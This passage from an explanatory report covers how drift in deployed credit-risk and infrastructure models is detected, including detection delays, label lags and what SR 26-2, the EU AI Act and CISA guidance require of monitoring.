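The stronger borrowers had moved out of the lowest group, so those who remained paid late more often. A lender that applied the group's old late-payment rate to new applicants in that group would have underestimated their risk. Yet the PSI between the two sets of shares is only 0.05, which by convention requires no action. Using ten bins instead of these three would give a somewhat higher value, but PSI can't measure a change in risk at a given score.

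In CFPB's study of credit cards, as with the income model, the type of shift depends on which input is used. Cards opened from 2021 to 2023 went bad faster than older ones, partly because a given score now represented more risk, which is concept shift. CFPB then replaced each score with its rank among all consumers. Measured by rank, lenders had accepted more people from the bottom of the range. The share of new cards that went to people ranked between 10% and 14% rose from 2.6% in 2016–2019 to 5.8% in 2020–2023. When CFPB reweighted the newer cards to match the older mix of ranks, they went bad at almost the same speed as the older cards, so most of the increase was covariate shift in rank.

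A lender that monitored applicants' ranks would have seen an early sign of this. The average new cardholder's rank fell from around 50% before the pandemic to 42% in 2021, before most of the bad debts appeared. The CFPB notes that lenders who ignored the general rise in scores may not have realized how much risk they were taking on.

### Wrong probabilities with the right ranking

The companies that produce credit scores promise only to rank borrowers by risk. FICO, whose scores most US lenders use, says that the odds of repayment at a given score shift over time. A lender that sets interest rates from predicted probabilities can therefore lose money even if the ranking stays accurate.

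*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern at the online lender LendingClub. Shoeibi and colleagues trained models on loans from 2013 and applied them to loans from 2016, when the default rate was 23.3%, up from 15.6%. The models ranked borrowers about as well as before, and retraining on 2016 loans improved the ranking little. Most of the damage was to the predicted probabilities, and multiplying every borrower's odds of default by the same factor largely repaired it. An increase in the default rate from 15.6% to 23.3% multiplies the odds by about 1.64, which would raise a prediction of 10% to about 15%. Shoeibi and colleagues could not determine why the default rate rose, and their method would have missed subtle changes in the relation between inputs and defaults.

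A credit score's ranking of borrowers can deteriorate too. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) reports a large drop in the rank correlation between credit scores and later defaults during the 2007–2009 recession, while the correlation for its own neural network was stable.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) develops monitors that separate the two problems. One tests whether the number of events is too high or too low. The other takes that number as given and tests only which loans are affected. Suppose a model gives two loans odds of 0.2 and 0.1, and exactly one of them has the event. The chance that it is the first is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or two-thirds. If a change in the economy doubles both odds, the chance is still two-thirds, so a rise like this across all loans can't cause a false alarm about the ranking.

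Xu applied the monitors to US mortgages, with early repayment as the event. Lenders observe early repayment in the month it happens, so the label delay is much shorter than for defaults. Monitoring began in January 2016, and the monitor of the number of early repayments raised its first alarm in January 2018, for a model retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. A monitor of which loans were repaid early raised an alarm for the frozen model in April 2018, when the link between its scores and early repayment had weakened. In simulations where this link did not change, only about 2% of runs had a false alarm over almost ten years.

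Xu also found that, between 2004 and 2015, random variation and changes in the mix and number of events reproduced 78% of the variance in the retrained model's monthly AUC (95% interval 57% to 100%). A single month of low AUC is therefore weak evidence that the model's ranking has deteriorated.

### Using early late payments

Lenders can shorten the wait for defaults by tracking borrowers who are 30 days late, since a loan has to be 30 days late before it can be 90 days late. *Disentangling Liquidity-Constrained from Strategic Default* (2026) shows this sequence in US hotel loans during the pandemic. From May 2020, about two months after the first lockdowns, many loans became 30 to 60 days late, and then 60 to 90 days late.

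The early signal can save time even when it is weaker. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and accepts one false alarm every ten years, or every 120,000 loans, and that a change makes new loans 50% more likely to go bad. The table applies the first-order CUSUM formula to invented rates.

| Signal | Rate before | Rate after | Loans needed | Time to collect them | Wait for each outcome | Total delay |
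|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days late within 3 months | 2% | 3% | 5,280 | 5.3 months | 3 months | 8.3 months |
| Default within 12 months | 4% | 6% | 2,580 | 2.6 months | 12 months | 14.6 months |

The early signal needs twice as many loans but raises the alarm about six months sooner.

Lenders should compare loans of the same age, because new loans lower the overall share of late loans before their borrowers have had time to miss a payment. If 4% of 10,000 existing loans are late and the lender adds 10,000 new ones, the share falls to 2%. CFPB compared cards by age and found that more than 6% of those opened from 2021 to 2023 were seriously late within 15 months, a level that cards opened earlier took at least 24 months to reach. A lender that compared the two groups at 15 months would have detected the difference without waiting for the final default rates.

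An early signal such as 30-day lateness is useful only while late payers go on to default at about the usual rate. If more of them catch up than before, a rise in lateness exaggerates the coming losses. In 2020, lateness understated losses because many borrowers who had stopped paying were in forbearance and were not recorded as 30 days late. Lenders that offer such relief need to count those borrowers separately and check how many resume payments when the relief ends.

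## What bank supervisors, the EU AI Act and US agencies require of monitoring

None of the main rules on monitoring sets a deadline for operators to detect that a model has begun to fail. US bank supervisors let each bank decide how often to check its models. The EU AI Act sets deadlines in days, but they start only when someone learns of an incident. The guidance that US agencies and their foreign partners wrote for infrastructure operators is voluntary.

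### US banks: no minimum frequency

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 describes ongoing monitoring as evaluating how closely a model's performance matches expectations, given that products, clients, data or market conditions may change. Banks also compare the model's outputs with real outcomes, and they may need to adjust or rebuild the model if the two keep differing by more than the bank's own threshold. How often a bank produces monitoring reports depends on the type of model, the availability of new data and the model's materiality, which combines the model's purpose with the amount of business it affects. A scorecard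 that decides most of a bank's consumer loans would need closer attention than a model that picks customers for a mailing.

A lender could cite the availability of new data to justify infrequent checks, since a full set of defaults takes a year or more to arrive. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 has no such minimum. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdraws 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

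SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that they will not criticize a bank for departing from it. According to a footnote, they can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A supervisor could use that power against a bank that left a failing credit model unmonitored, but would have to show that the practice was unsafe, and a slow monitor would not be enough to show that.

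SR 26-2 covers AI models other than generative and agentic ones. This could leave a gap where a bank combines covered and excluded models. Suppose a language model reads applicants' payslips and passes their income to a scorecard. An update to the language model could suddenly shift the scorecard's inputs, but the guidance covers only the scorecard. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies leave the controls for such tools to each bank. In April, the OCC announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models.

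Euro-area banks face stricter, binding rules for some of their models. The European Central Bank supervises the largest of these banks under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation. A bank that calculates its capital needs with its own models must review its risk estimates at least once a year. It must also compare actual default rates with predicted ones and analyse the reasons when they differ by more than expected. These duties don't cover a scorecard that the bank uses only to approve loans.

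An annual review also doesn't guarantee detection within a year. Suppose new loans become riskier in January 2027, and the bank reviews its model every December using loans with at least twelve months of outcomes. The December 2027 review covers only loans made by December 2026. The first review to include the riskier loans is in December 2028, 23 months after the change.

### Which systems the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

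The AI Act places its monitoring duties on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, so a bank that builds its own credit model is a provider. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores. It exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, so the card-fraud models described earlier are not high-risk under this heading.

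The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists six areas of infrastructure in which a system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A system in these areas is high-risk only if its provider intends it as a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines this as a component that serves to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Its preamble excludes systems meant only to improve efficiency or performance from the first half of this definition.

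The preamble to the original Act lists water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component and excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A model that warns of dangerous pressure would therefore probably count, while a detector sold only to catch cyberattacks, like those in the water-network competition, probably would not. An electricity demand forecast is harder to classify because it is mainly used to schedule power plants efficiently, but a large enough error could contribute to a blackout that endangers people.

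### The duty to monitor

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data actively and systematically, rather than wait for complaints, for as long as the system is in use. The monitoring must follow a written plan and be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Providers use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include an appropriate level of accuracy.

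The Act sets no numerical limit on how long monitoring can take to reveal a problem. Recital 155, part of the Act's preamble, refers only to corrective action "in a timely manner". The original Act required the European Commission to impose a single template for the monitoring plan, which could have included a limit. The July amendment removed that power so that providers would have more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027.

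Banks may build the monitoring that the AI Act requires into the systems they already run under financial services law, if the level of protection is equivalent. A bank could add its credit scorecard to its existing model reviews, but an annual review alone might not satisfy the Act's duty to collect data actively.

### When the reporting clock starts

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission (2025) repeats the article's definition of a serious incident in its draft guidance.

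| Serious incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

Every period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. Providers must report sooner if they establish a likely causal link sooner, and they can send an incomplete report first.

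Suppose a water utility replaces a sensor on March 1, and a purchased model starts to underestimate the pressure in a main. The main bursts on March 20 and floods several buildings. On April 5, engineers trace the burst to the model. The model's supplier must report by April 4 if it is considered aware from the day of the burst, or by April 20 if it is considered aware only from the day the engineers made the connection. In both cases, the 19 days of wrong estimates before the burst don't count toward the deadline.

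A detection delay can last months without breaching Article 73 of the EU AI Act. An alarm that the model's error has risen doesn't start the reporting period, because a reportable incident requires harm. A slow monitor may even postpone the reporting deadline, since the provider learns later that its system was involved. Only the duty to monitor actively counters this incentive to monitor slowly, and it sets no time limit for detection.

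Most failures of credit models would never be reported as serious incidents. If a scorecard underestimates risk, the lender loses money, which is not a serious incident. If the scorecard starts to discriminate unlawfully, that could count as a breach of fundamental rights, but the lender would notice only by comparing results between groups.

The two-day deadline for infrastructure may apply to few companies, because providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under EU law must report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance applies this rule to critical infrastructure covered by the NIS2 cybersecurity directive. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, also counted from when the company becomes aware of the incident. A software supplier that NIS2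 doesn't cover would still have to meet the two-day limit.

Providers must investigate an incident without delay, but they must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. If a model updates itself daily on new data, the version that caused the harm may no longer exist when the investigation starts. Providers can avoid this by saving each version along with the data it used.

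### When the EU duties apply

The July 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify and govern high-risk systems. They apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including credit and critical infrastructure. They apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices.

It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and reporting, take effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026 still holds for provisions without a date of their own. Neither article has one, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives August 2026. But the provisions that define a high-risk system don't apply yet, so authorities probably can't hold anyone to these duties before December 2027. The National Law Review reports that the obligations for credit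 assessment and critical infrastructure are moving to that date.

Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules apply, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities, in which case it must comply by August 2, 2030. A private lender that deploys a scorecard in 2026 and never redesigns it could therefore avoid the monitoring duty indefinitely, even though an older model's training data is more likely to differ from current data. If authorities treat retraining as a significant change, lenders will also have a reason to delay it.

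### Drift, alarms and fallback in infrastructure

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and generators. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with other agencies from the United States and six other countries. It warns that models can lose accuracy when they receive data unlike their training data, or when a plant changes its production process. It advises operators to log the model's inputs and outputs and to set safe operating bounds that reveal drift.

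The guidance discusses false alarms almost as much as missed failures. False alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns and distract operators, who may then make mistakes. CISA and its partners recommend comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a monitor checks a pump every hour, has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, and catches 90% of real faults. With two real faults a year, it would raise about 88 false alarms and 1.8 correct ones, so only about one alarm in 50 would be real.

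One example in the guidance is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Its targets include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but none covers how soon staff should notice that the model has stopped working. The guidance suggests checking the model's downtime predictions for outliers. That could catch a sudden fault, but a slow drift might produce no outliers, and the check can't detect new causes of generator failure that leave sensor readings looking normal.

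Checking such a model against outcomes is also difficult. It takes up to 30 days to learn whether a predicted failure occurs, and if engineers replace the part after a warning, nobody learns whether the generator would have failed. Similarly, a bank that blocks a payment doesn't learn whether it was fraudulent.

The guidance's most concrete advice is about what to do after detection. Operators should set thresholds at which they stop using the AI system and return to conventional automation or manual control. They should also add the system's possible failures to their emergency procedures, including how to bypass it. This fallback reduces the harm from each failure because operators don't have to wait for a repaired model. It works only if staff can still run the plant without AI, and the guidance warns that they may lose those skills without practice.

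CISA and its partners advise particular caution when AI controls equipment directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They recommend limiting such control unless a person is involved in the decisions. A person's involvement offers little protection if the process moves faster than they can respond, as with the nearly full tank that needed an automatic shut-off.

### What practitioners report

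These rules lack numbers partly because monitoring practice is still unsettled. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with more than 250 participants for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a report for the US standards agency NIST. They focused mainly on generative AI, but many of the difficulties are the same for other models.

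Participants listed detecting drift as an obstacle, and one asked how to tell "when a model becomes stale". Some doubted that operators had established a performance baseline, and wanted agreed thresholds at which a deviation would trigger a review. Others lacked reliable true outcomes to compare with the model's answers. One asked how monitoring for drift changes when operators intervene more quickly. This matters because, in the French load forecasts, the model's errors no longer revealed the change in demand once the model had adapted.

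Participants did not agree on how often to monitor. They asked whether "continuous" monitoring means literally continuous, and whether checks should follow a schedule or be triggered by particular events. The statistics covered earlier help answer these questions. Checking more often shortens the detection delay only if new evidence has arrived since the last check, so a daily test of defaults adds little when a lender receives outcomes once a month. Events such as a software update or a lockdown justify an immediate check because they make a change more likely.

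Rao and colleagues worked from notes and did not report how many participants held each view, so their findings show which problems practitioners face but not how common each one is.

### Should regulators set detection targets?

Some of the workshop participants wanted standards for judging monitoring. Without a numerical standard, a supervisor can't easily tell a good monitor from a poor one. One lender could take three weeks to detect a failure and another could take three years to detect the same failure, and both could claim to have monitored in proportion to the risk.

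If the choice is left to operators, a company that weighs only its own losses will also accept a longer detection delay than its customers would. For example, a lender that wrongly rejects applicants loses some business, but the applicants may lose the chance to buy a home. A detection target would also remove the advantage that companies with slow monitors have under Article 73, because it would measure time from the failure rather than from awareness of an incident.

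The main objection to a fixed limit on detection time is that no single number suits every model. By the earlier calculation, detecting a rise in error from 10% to 14% takes about 370 labelled predictions. An operator making 1,000 predictions an hour, with immediate labels, would collect these in about 22 minutes. An operator making 20 a day would need more than 18 days, and a lender would also have to wait a year for defaults. Only the first operator could meet a ten-day limit, and it would do so easily. The Federal Reserve similarly argues that the same model can carry different risks at banks depending on its use.

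Operators could also meet a target in ways that worsen monitoring, such as lowering the alarm threshold and accepting more false alarms. A lender with a three-month limit would have to rely on changes in its applicants, which often don't indicate harm. Workshop participants raised this concern as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once it becomes a target. A fixed number can also stay in use after its justification no longer holds, as the customary PSI thresholds have.

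These objections are strong against a single limit for all models, but weaker against requiring each operator to set and test its own limit. A usable target would have to state the size of the failure, the time allowed to detect it, the share of failures detected within that time and the false-alarm rate. For example, if the share of fraud it catches falls by a fifth, a fraud team might commit to detecting the drop within 60 days in nine cases out of ten, with at most one false alarm a year. A supervisor could check this by inserting artificial failures into old data and replaying it with the usual label delays. For physical equipment, the time allowed would depend on how quickly the process becomes dangerous.

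None of these texts requires such a target, but all of them allow one. Banks already set their own performance thresholds under SR 26-2 and could add a time limit to each. In the EU, the Commission could include a field for expected detection delay in its voluntary template, which is due three months before the credit and infrastructure rules apply.
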